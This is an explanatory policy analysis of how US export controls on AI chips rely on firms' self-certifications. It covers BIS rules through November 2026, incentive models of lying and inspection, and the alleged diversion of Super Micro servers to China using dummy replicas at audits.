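# How reliable firm self-certifications are in enforcing export controls on AI hardware

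## What firms certify when AI chips are exported

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technology can leave a country or reach certain users. The United States applies them to weapons and to dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that also have military or weapons uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the dual-use rules. BIS depends on self-certification for much of what it needs to know about a shipment, such as who the end user is. A self-certification is a firm's own signed or filed statement that a transaction meets the rules. A false one can allow diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user, place or use other than the one declared.

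The exported goods are data-centre chips and the servers built around them. Chips such as the H100, from the American designer Nvidia, do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models, and a typical server holds eight of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on these chips on October 7, 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the controls aim to limit the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain computing power for frontier AI models, which have both military and civilian uses.

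BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). With 8-bit numbers the chip performs twice as many operations, so the TPP is the same. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800.

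US law also applies to chips made abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, but their production depends on American technology, and the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips produced with such technology.

### From the chip designer to the cloud customer

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs a chip and pays a foundry to fabricate it. Foundries are subject to a separate due-diligence rule. A server maker buys the finished chips, combines them with memory and networking equipment, and sells the machines directly or through distributors and resellers. The buyer is often a data-centre operator, which supplies the power and cooling. The cloud customer, at the end of the chain, rents computing power over the internet and never handles the chips. Each firm usually deals only with its neighbours in the chain, so a designer may know its distributor well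 but know the final user only as a name on a form.

| Step | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Who receives it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a server maker, distributor or reseller | The buyer | Compliance with US export rules, often with limits on resale | The seller, by contract | Damages, loss of future supply |
| Order for a named end user | The end user or an intermediary | An end-user statement: who will use the goods, where and for what | The seller, who may pass it to BIS | Contract remedies, and legal penalties if the statement supports an export |
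| Licence application | The exporter | The goods, the parties and the end use | BIS | Criminal and civil penalties, loss of export rights |
| Shipment from the United States | The exporter or its freight forwarder | The goods, the consignee and the country of ultimate destination | The US government, through an electronic filing system | The same penalties |
| Resale or movement abroad | Whoever moves the goods | Nothing to the US government, unless the firm applies for a licence | BIS, if there is an application | Penalties for an unlicensed transfer |
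| Rental of computing power | The cloud customer | Its identity, ownership and intended use | The data-centre operator | Contract remedies, and the operator's own licence duty since November 2026 |

Deceiving the government carries heavy penalties. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each wilful violation. Civil fines under the Act can reach the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also bar a firm from taking part in any US exports. By contrast, a broken promise to a distributor is mainly a matter between the two companies, and a distributor that has been paid may have little reason to pursue it.

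The end-user statement falls between the two. One example is BIS Form 711, which names the end user and end use of American goods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2010), in a case about radio parts, reproduces the form's wording. Signers certify that the facts are true "to the best of our knowledge" and accept that a false statement or a concealed fact may bring imprisonment, a fine or exclusion from US trade. They also promise to report any later change of facts or intentions to the American exporter, so BIS does not hear of a change unless the exporter passes it on.

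The same case, as the grand jury alleged it, shows how a private statement becomes an official one. In June 2007 a buyer in Singapore asked a Minnesota manufacturer for 6,000 radio modules. When the manufacturer asked about the end use and end user, the buyer replied that the modules were for "a local customer in Singapore". The manufacturer would not go below $93.50 apiece without more detail. A second Singapore company then took up the order and by August had a price of $69.30. The manufacturer shipped the first 700 modules that month. Its invoice and its export declaration to the Commerce Department both named Singapore as the ultimate destination, and the invoice noted that diversion from there was contrary to US law. Nine days after the shipment left the United States, the modules were on their way to Iran.

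On this account, the manufacturer filed a false declaration without knowing it was false. It had asked about the end user and printed the legal warning, but it could only put what its customer had told it on the government's form. The export regulations also apply to the customer in this case, because they forbid misleading BIS through another person as well as directly. But prosecutors can usually take action against an American exporter, which has offices and bank accounts in the country, far more easily than against a trading company overseas.

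The filing system also records only exports from the United States. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, or from that data centre to another country, may need a US licence, but it generates no US export filing. If nobody applies for the licence, the only records of the shipment are those that the firms and the local customs authorities keep.

### What a firm has to know

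Many duties in the export regulations bind a firm only if it has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney explains in *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) that this includes positive knowledge, substantial certainty, and awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS may infer that awareness when a firm consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids learning them. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff never to ask where the servers are going.

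The regulations put this standard into practice with a list of red flags, which are signs that something is wrong with an order. For example, a customer may order equipment that does not fit its business, give a freight forwarder's address as the final destination, or be reluctant to discuss end use. A seller that finds a red flag must investigate it and, if the doubt remains, should hold the shipment or refer the matter to BIS.

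When there is no red flag, the exporter has no general duty to verify what the customer has told it, unless another provision expressly requires more. A plausible false statement therefore leaves an honest seller without "knowledge", so the duties that depend on knowledge do not apply, and BIS receives no warning.

Some duties do not depend on what the exporter knows. A chip that needs a licence because of its destination country needs one whatever the exporter believes about the buyer, and BIS can impose a civil fine for shipping without it. The newest rules distinguish between controls on destinations and controls on known uses.

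A third kind of control depends on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur is therefore covered, even though Malaysia is not under embargo. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026) traces the history of this test, whose status became uncertain after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing a broader set of rules in 2025. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that the test still applied. Hogan Lovells notes that data centres holding unlicensed chips could nevertheless keep using them until further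 notice.

The headquarters test can be hard for sellers to apply because it is often difficult to check who ultimately owns a private company, which may be held through holding companies in several jurisdictions. The customer is usually best placed to provide this information. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, advised exporters and resellers to carry out thorough due diligence on the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. A seller's inquiries into its buyers are called customer checks, or know-your-customer checks.

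### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds firms while BIS takes public comments until January 19, 2027. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. It also adds a control on five destinations and another on data centres.

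Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Reuters connected the timing to pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had knowingly ignored chip smuggling (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Straits Times, 2026). Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' export controls (*US chip export control*, AsiaOne, 2026).

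This control does not depend on anyone's knowledge. An ordinary sale to a Malaysian buyer now requires an application that officials read before the goods leave, which is a real improvement over a signed form kept in a distributor's files. But much of the application is the applicant's own account of the buyer, and the applicant got most of that information from the buyer.

An exclusion lets exporters supply companies in the five countries without a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Enforcement relies more on the firm's word here, because the exporter decides whether the buyer qualifies, ships the chips and reports the export without a licence officer's involvement. The buyer's status is easy to confirm for a large American cloud company, but for a recently formed company with a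 US address and foreign investors, the reliability of the claim depends on how closely the exporter has looked at who controls the buyer.

The data-centre control closes an older opening. In 2009 BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in a third country. BIS now wants its treatment of remote access to match its treatment of physical shipments, a purpose it set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.)

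Under the new control, an exporter needs a licence if it has knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to firms headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to firms with an ultimate parent there. BIS will review these applications case by case. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. With the H100 at about 15,800,

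12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or about 95 servers of eight chips each. Newer chips reach the line sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so some 333 of them are enough. An operator with 10,000 H100s would cross the threshold by renting out less than 8 per cent of them to Chinese-headquartered customers.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later begins to serve Chinese-headquartered firms above the threshold, its owner or operator must obtain a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already providing such services when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face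 future export restrictions". The control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

Nearly every term in this control describes something that only the operator can see. The operator knows how many chips a customer is using this month, whether two sites share workloads, and whether a customer's software is recommending products or training a language model. Even the operator may know only part of this, since a customer can be a reseller of computing power. One rental business, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, is already under suspicion of possible diversion. The exporter is further removed from the customers than the operator is, and its duty depends on what it knows at the time of sale about services that someone else will provide later. The natural way for it to find out is to ask for a written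 assurance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to strengthen those assurances. It requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on the firms they supply, and to find out whether anyone in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. This express duty to inquire leaves sellers less free to accept a customer's statement when nothing looks wrong, and makes careless sellers easier to punish. But private firms still conduct the inquiry, and they earn money only if the sale goes through.

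BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and new licence requirements. This gives the five governments their own reason to examine what local companies declare.

### The terms for H200-class chips sold to China

Sales to China itself follow a separate and more elaborate procedure. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to send high-performance AI chips there under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15, moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but more and faster memory, qualifies. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900,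 just under the limit, but Nvidia's B200 does not.

An applicant must make nine certifications to get case-by-case review. Most combine a promise with supporting data, and they differ in whose knowledge they rely on.

| What the applicant certifies or supplies | Who holds the underlying fact |
|---|---|
| The number of units already shipped to US customers, the chip's specifications, and an explanation of any change in them | The exporter |
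| Sufficient US supply, so that no American order is delayed and no foundry capacity moves away from American customers | The exporter |
| Total TPP sent to China and Macau of no more than 50 per cent of the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States | The exporter |
| No military, military-intelligence or weapons use or user, and no blacklisted party, including by remote access | The buyer |
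| A description of the buyer's own customer checks against such remote access | The buyer |
| A list of intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela | The buyer |
| If the buyer rents out computing power: no barred users, no transfer of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users, and no remote access for barred parties to algorithms trained on the chips | The buyer and its customers |
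| A description of physical security at the receiving site | The buyer |
| Review of every shipment by an independent testing laboratory before export | The laboratory |

The first three concern the exporter's own records, which BIS can inspect in the United States. The next five concern events in China after the chips arrive. An American exporter can pass on what the buyer tells it about remote users and model weights, but it has few means of observing either. The buyer is promising how it and its customers will behave in a country where US officials cannot inspect at will.

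The rule's only outside check is the laboratory, which must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and hold no financial stake in any party to the transaction. It confirms that the chips perform at or below the level stated in the application, and may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. This guards against an exporter shipping more powerful chips than it described, but gives no information about who will use them. The laboratory therefore verifies only the specifications of a commercial product, which were probably the least doubtful statement in the application.

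BIS reserves the right to check the rest. The rule commits it to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it deems appropriate, but names none. The agency's paperwork estimate suggests that it expected the applications to take little work. It projected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

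The opening is also narrower than the headlines suggested, covering only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips re-exported from other countries, and to Chinese-headquartered firms that want H200s for data centres elsewhere. *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (Loveless, 2026) reports that the US government takes a 25 per cent cut, and *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes a parallel increase in US tariffs on chips of the same performance class. The January rule set terms for considering sales but did not approve any. Each export needs its own licence, and because US law keeps licence applications confidential, the published terms do not show how many chips have gone to China under them.

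The laboratory test is a small example of evidence from outside the firm. Two broader alternatives to relying on a firm's word are third-party audits and on-chip verification. In a third-party audit, someone other than the firm or the government inspects records or equipment. On-chip verification uses a chip's own hardware or software to produce evidence of its identity, location or state.

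## What incentive theory predicts about a signed statement

An honest buyer will sign an end-user statement, but a buyer that intends to send the servers elsewhere may sign one too. A seller or an official can learn from the signature only to the extent that these two kinds of buyer behave differently when asked to sign.

### When a signature carries information

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer in numbers. Suppose that 10 of every 100 buyers plan to divert and that all 100 sign. The signers include the same 10 diverters, so the risk is still 10 per cent. Now suppose that a fifth of the diverters refuse to sign. Eight diverters and 90 honest buyers remain, and the risk that a given signer plans to divert is

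8 ÷ (8 + 90) ≈ 8 per cent.

That is a small improvement. About nine in ten diverters would have to refuse to sign for the risk among signers to fall to 1 per cent.

Honest buyers may also refuse to sign. A legitimate cloud company, for example, may balk at a form that asks for its full customer list. If 9 of the 90 honest buyers refuse while every diverter signs, the risk that a signer is a diverter rises to 11 per cent (10 ÷ 91). A more demanding form therefore helps only if it deters a larger share of diverters than of honest buyers, which means that signing falsely has to expose the diverter to some loss.

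### When lying pays

The economics of crime gives a way to work out how large that cost must be. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from other uses of their time and resources. Applied to a false certificate, the calculation has three parts: the gain from the diverted sale (G), the penalty if the authorities prove the lie (F) and the probability that they do (p). If a firm that is caught loses its gain and also pays the penalty, lying pays when

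(1 − p) × G > p × F, or p < G ÷ (G + F).

If a lie would gain a firm $20 million and the penalty is $200 million, a firm that cares only about its expected financial payoff will lie when it thinks its chance of being caught is below 20 ÷ 220, or about 9 per cent. In Becker's own version, the offender keeps the gain even when caught, so the threshold is 20 ÷ 200, or 10 per cent. US law has elements of both. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export violations requires a convicted person to forfeit the gross proceeds, but it does not attach automatic forfeiture to civil fines.

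A $200 million penalty is realistic for a large order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could fine a firm up to that amount for one violation on a $100 million sale. In February 2026, it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials the statutory maximum of $252 million over goods worth about $126 million. For small transactions, the limit is a fixed sum, $374,474 according to the BIS *Penalties* page. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts.

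Because the maximum fine grows with the transaction, the formula depends on the gain as a share of the sale price, not on the size of the deal. The *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a U.S. Senate bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act, would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, which would change the threshold as follows.

| Gain as a share of the sale price | Threshold with a fine of twice the value | Threshold with a fine of four times the value |
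|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 9 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 33 per cent | 20 per cent |

When export controls keep more chips out of a prohibited market, chips become scarcer there, so a firm gains more from a false certification that goes undetected.

BIS's enforcement chief told a House subcommittee that current penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He compared the fixed maximum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that applies to arms exports. That comparison matters little for AI servers, because the maximum for any order above about $187,000 is twice the order's value. Doubling that multiple, as the bill proposes, would matter much more. In September 2026, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026)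 described legislation to raise fines as still pending.

The other half of the calculation, the probability p of being caught, is much harder to observe because undetected diversions leave no record. According to Peters, BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in funding in fiscal year 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. These figures suggest that enforcement pays for itself, but they don't show whether the authorities catch one liar in three or one in thirty. Peters also told Congress that the agency's resources were "spread thin".

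### Companies with nothing to lose

Becker found that a higher penalty can make up for a lower chance of conviction when the offender is risk-neutral. A government could therefore save money on investigators and rely on enormous fines, but only if the offender can pay them.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when it cannot. A person with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all that a court can take. Shavell was writing about accidents, but the same limit applies to a shell company, a firm with few assets or operations of its own. If a shell can lose only $1 million, the threshold for the same $20 million gain is

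20 ÷ (20 + 1) ≈ 95 per cent.

A shell company with $1 million to lose might gain $20 million by signing a false statement. The authorities would have to catch almost every such company to make lying unprofitable, even if they recovered the gain from each one they caught. If the owners have already taken the $20 million out, no fine on the company will deter them, even if detection is certain, because the company has only $1 million left to lose.

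The same certificate can deter an established distributor from lying but have almost no effect on a shell company registered last month. Both face the same maximum penalty, but only the distributor has assets to lose, so doubling the statutory fine would not change the shell company's incentives.

A director cannot avoid prison by keeping the company poor, so the maximum sentence of twenty years could deter the person behind a shell, provided that US authorities can identify that person and arrest or extradite them. Another remedy is to make the buyer post a bond, which it forfeits if it diverts the chips. Shavell (2005) analysed similar rules, which make people hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance before they engage in a risky activity. A shell with $1 million of its own and a $49 million bond would have $50 million at stake, and its threshold would fall from 95 to 29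 per cent. Honest start-ups would also have to tie up capital or pay a bank to guarantee the bond.

### The inspector's side

So far p has been a fixed number, but officials choose whom to check, and firms can respond to that choice. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether an "inspectee" keeps to legal obligations that it has an incentive to violate (von Stengel, 2014). The study of these games grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

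In the simplest version, the inspector decides whether to check and the firm decides whether to lie, neither knowing the other's choice, and a check always exposes a lie. If the inspector never checked, every firm would lie, but if every firm lied, the inspector would check them all and firms would no longer gain by lying. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The inspector checks at the rate G ÷ (G + F), the threshold from the previous calculation, which leaves the firm indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Firms lie just often enough that the expected value of a check equals its cost. If a check costs $20,000 and exposing a diversion is worth $1 million to the agency, firms lie 2 per cent of the time.

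In this version of the game, a higher fine lets the inspector check less often but does not change how often firms lie. Von Stengel describes, however, how an inspector can induce legal behaviour, for as long as inspections remain, by committing in advance to a random pattern of inspections. On the earlier figures, an agency that committed to checking 10 per cent of established firms at random would make lying unprofitable for all of them, but for the shells it would have to check more than 95 per cent.

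According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), an inspector aims first to deter violations and second to detect any that still occur as surely and as early as possible. A certificate alone does little for either aim, since any firm can sign one, but it can help by giving the inspector something definite to check, such as an address.

### The advantage of not asking

Sellers are usually not the ones lying, but the knowledge standard can discourage them from investigating. Consider a distributor that stands to earn $2 million on an order, sees no red flags and privately estimates a 10 per cent chance of diversion. If it investigates thoroughly and finds a problem, it must either give up the sale or proceed knowingly and face the penalties. Investigating therefore costs it $200,000 in expected profit, plus the cost of the inquiry. If it accepts the buyer's signed statement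 instead, it keeps the profit and faces little risk of penalties where liability depends on knowledge.

The law already treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, which covers the crudest cases. This rule is less effective against a seller that asks the usual questions, gets the usual answers and stops there. To punish that seller, BIS has to show that the seller disregarded something specific.

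Responsibility is also spread more thinly when goods pass through several firms. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, transport or finance an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so each firm answers for what it knew itself. A freight company may notice an odd delivery address, and a reseller an odd payment, without either seeing enough to count as knowledge. If each firm passes on a doubt half the time, a doubt that has to pass through three firms reaches the exporter one time in eight. Each firm also holds a signed statement from its neighbour, which gives it a reason not to look further. If the poorest company in the chain made the false statement, the easiest liability to prove falls on the firm least able to pay.

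Chip fabrication has had the same problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was concerned that some chip designers had misrepresented the performance and intended end use of their designs to the factories making them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a foundry to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless it can show otherwise in one of several specified ways. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule of November 2026 narrows those options for chips from designers that lack "approved" or "authorized" status. Under this presumption, a foundry gains nothing by staying ignorant, because a chip it knows too little about counts as controlled.

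An express duty to inquire, like the one the November rule places on chip exporters and data centres, works more like a negligence rule, under which a party pays for harm only if it was careless. Shavell compared this rule with strict liability, under which a party pays for any harm it causes. Parties with moderate assets take more care under the negligence rule, because proper care frees them from liability. Parties with very few assets are careless under both rules. This partly supports due-diligence duties for mid-sized distributors, provided BIS can tell real diligence from good paperwork.

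### What a false certificate adds

Certificates are still useful, mainly after a firm has lied on one, because the signed statement then raises both the penalty and the chance of proving the case.

Under the U.S. Code, a false or misleading certification is a separate offence from the unlicensed export, even for a buyer that deceives BIS only through an exporter. This matters most when the goods have disappeared, because prosecutors may be able to show that the named end user never received a server, or never existed, even if they cannot show where the server ended up.

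Criminal penalties require wilfulness, and a signed statement makes that easier to prove because someone who has signed a page describing the rule will struggle to claim ignorance of it. The page also records the signer, the date and a specific claim that investigators can compare with shipping records. Suppose that the authorities notice 12 per cent of diversions, and can prove half of those without a signed statement and nine-tenths with one. The statement then raises p from 6 per cent to nearly 11 per cent, which is above the established firm's 9 per cent threshold in the earlier example. It makes no difference to the shell, whose threshold is 95 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap form can be worth having even if it screens out almost nobody.

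The law also treats each certification as continuing in effect. Anyone who has made one to the Commerce Department about a licence or other authorisation must report any material change in writing as soon as a reasonably prudent person would know of it. The signer therefore has a continuing duty to self-report, and economists regard self-reports as more informative than certificates of compliance. Both honest and dishonest firms would want to submit a certificate, but an innocent firm has no reason to report a violation, since doing so is against its interest.

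Regulators can encourage such reports by charging a firm that comes forward roughly what it already expects to pay. For a firm with a 5 per cent chance of a $200 million fine, the charge would be $10 million. Deterrence stays about the same, and investigators can concentrate on the firms that stay silent. The U.S. Code allows for a reduced charge by letting BIS consider a violator's cooperation in disclosing a violation when it sets civil fines. A shell company facing the same odds expects to lose only $50,000, so it would come forward only if the charge were below that. The duty to update is most useful when an honest buyer's plans change after signing, because a buyer that lied from the start has little reason to correct its statement.

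### Costs outside the formula

An established firm often fears losing future business more than being fined. After a criminal conviction, a ban on exporting can last up to ten years. For a distributor that earns $30 million a year from American chips, a ten-year ban would cost $300 million before discounting. Adding that to the $200 million fine lowers the threshold for a $20 million gain from 9 to about 4 per cent. Nvidia or a server maker can also stop supplying a distributor it distrusts without proving anything in court, and banks and other customers may leave as well. A company set up for a single deal has no future business to lose. However, the ban after a conviction can extend to parties connected with the offender through ownership, control or a position of responsibility, which gives BIS some leverage over people who might otherwise start again under a new name.

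The formula also treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but an employee could expect to gain from arranging a false certificate even if the company stands to lose heavily. A sales manager may collect a commission this quarter and may have left by the time the company pays the fine three years later. A threshold calculated from the firm's balance sheet can therefore overstate how well the certificate deters diversion. Other employees make a false certificate riskier. A warehouse worker or compliance officer who gets no share of the gain has little reason to keep a diversion secret, and each additional person who knows about it raises the chance that someone will report it.

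## Criminal cases over diverted AI servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York accused a co-founder of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a listed Californian server maker, of helping a customer deceive the company's own compliance staff. The customer, a business in Southeast Asia, declared itself the end user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers it bought, but prosecutors say the real buyers were in China.

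Few cases offer so much detail on how a self-certification can fail, but most of it is still allegation. A grand jury can indict after hearing only the prosecution's side and needs to find only probable cause, whereas a conviction at trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the offences in the plea, but not necessarily everything in the indictment. Of the three men first charged over the Super Micro servers, one has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and one has not appeared in court.

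### The alleged scheme at Super Micro

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The department identifies the buyer only as "Company-1", which Quartz (2026) links to OBON, a Thai firm.

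According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of Company-1 to order servers in Company-1's name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then used a logistics firm to repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, which nobody involved had a licence to do. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023 and lists the chips as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200.

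The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, although news reports often treat it as the value of the diverted servers. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" went there over the life of the scheme, but they don't give a value.

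The number of servers is even less certain. A second release, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers" reaching Chinese customers, but also alleges that thousands of replicas were used in place of missing servers.

### How the safeguards allegedly failed

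Before Super Micro would allocate servers to Company-1, its compliance team had to be satisfied that Company-1 was the end user. Prosecutors say that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared the false documents together. An end-user statement is supposed to let a seller question a buyer, and it works only if the two have different interests. Here, senior people on the selling side allegedly helped write the buyer's answers, and they were well placed to know which answers their colleagues would accept. The US export-filing system was of little use as a second check, since it does not record shipments from Taiwan to other Asian countries.

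As Company-1's purchases grew, the compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment in NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang then allegedly took steps to have the holds removed. If the indictment is right about the holds, the team suspected enough to stop shipments, so a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) seems too harsh in saying that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. The team could not keep the shipments stopped when a board member in charge of winning business wanted them released.

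At an assumed price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers. If each drew 10 kilowatts, Company-1 would need about 83 megawatts before cooling, enough to fill a large data centre. Prosecutors say Chang helped to produce false lease agreements to suggest that the company had the space. The leases would have supported other false documents, and a reviewer who compared them with the orders would have found the two consistent.

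In August 2025, Super Micro sent its own auditor, not a third party, to check on its customer's servers. According to the indictment, Chang and Company-1's executives managed access to the sites and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The defendants had also filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas. The auditor may not have looked closely even at those. Prosecutors say he was away from the site, "entertaining himself at the front company's expense", in the words of The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

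Photographs released by the Justice Department show the replicas in a rented warehouse. That location alone should have been a warning, because servers in storage earn nothing, and a cloud company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on scarce chips normally wants them running as soon as possible. Even an honest count of genuine servers there would have confirmed only where they were that day, and would have provided little evidence about whether they would be used as declared.

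Quartz reports that BIS ordered a freeze on all shipments to the buyer within days of the steered audit, and that the freeze was still in force when the grand jury issued the indictment the following March.

The last check was a post-shipment verification by the Commerce Department in December 2025, a type of government visit known as an end-use check. Prosecutors say that some of the same replicas were used again, that Sun and another broker moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them before the visit, and that Sun then lied to the Commerce officer about servers that were already in China. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men preparing the replicas. That footage is the strongest evidence about the replicas that prosecutors have published, and it shows preparations that an officer walking round the warehouse would not have seen.

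It is harder to tell whether the replicas fooled the officer. Supermicro (2026) told its stakeholders that the scheme had deceived "both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". The Justice Department says only that the men staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. BIS had frozen shipments about four months earlier, so it was already suspicious, and deceiving the officer in December could at most have delayed the case.

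The department did not explain in its announcements what first exposed the scheme. The December visit came too late to have done so. The compliance team's holds, a tip, intelligence or financial records could each have exposed it and led to the August freeze.

The case also shows why several safeguards together can give much less protection than one might expect. Suppose each of four checks misses half of all diversions. If the misses are independent, one diversion in sixteen gets past all four. But if the same few people can write the documents, get holds lifted, influence the choice of auditor and decide what is in the warehouse, the checks tend to fail together, and the share that gets through may be closer to one in two. According to prosecutors, even the government's inspection depended on a site and serial numbers that the suspects had prepared.

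### What Sun admitted and Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026. Some accounts give the date as October 9, when the court filing became public. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* describes the documents as newly unsealed, which probably explains the difference.

Sun admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The first three match the charges of March 2026, and the obstruction count is additional. According to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), he made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027.

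By pleading guilty to conspiracy, Sun admitted that he had partners, since a conspiracy needs at least two people. Those partners may not have included Liaw, because prosecutors say that Company-1's executives and other brokers also took part. American courts do not treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof of another's guilt. The plea therefore most strongly supports the account of the December inspection, in which Sun allegedly took part himself. It gives much less support to the claim that Liaw and Chang had compliance holds removed, which is the most important allegation for judging a seller's internal controls.

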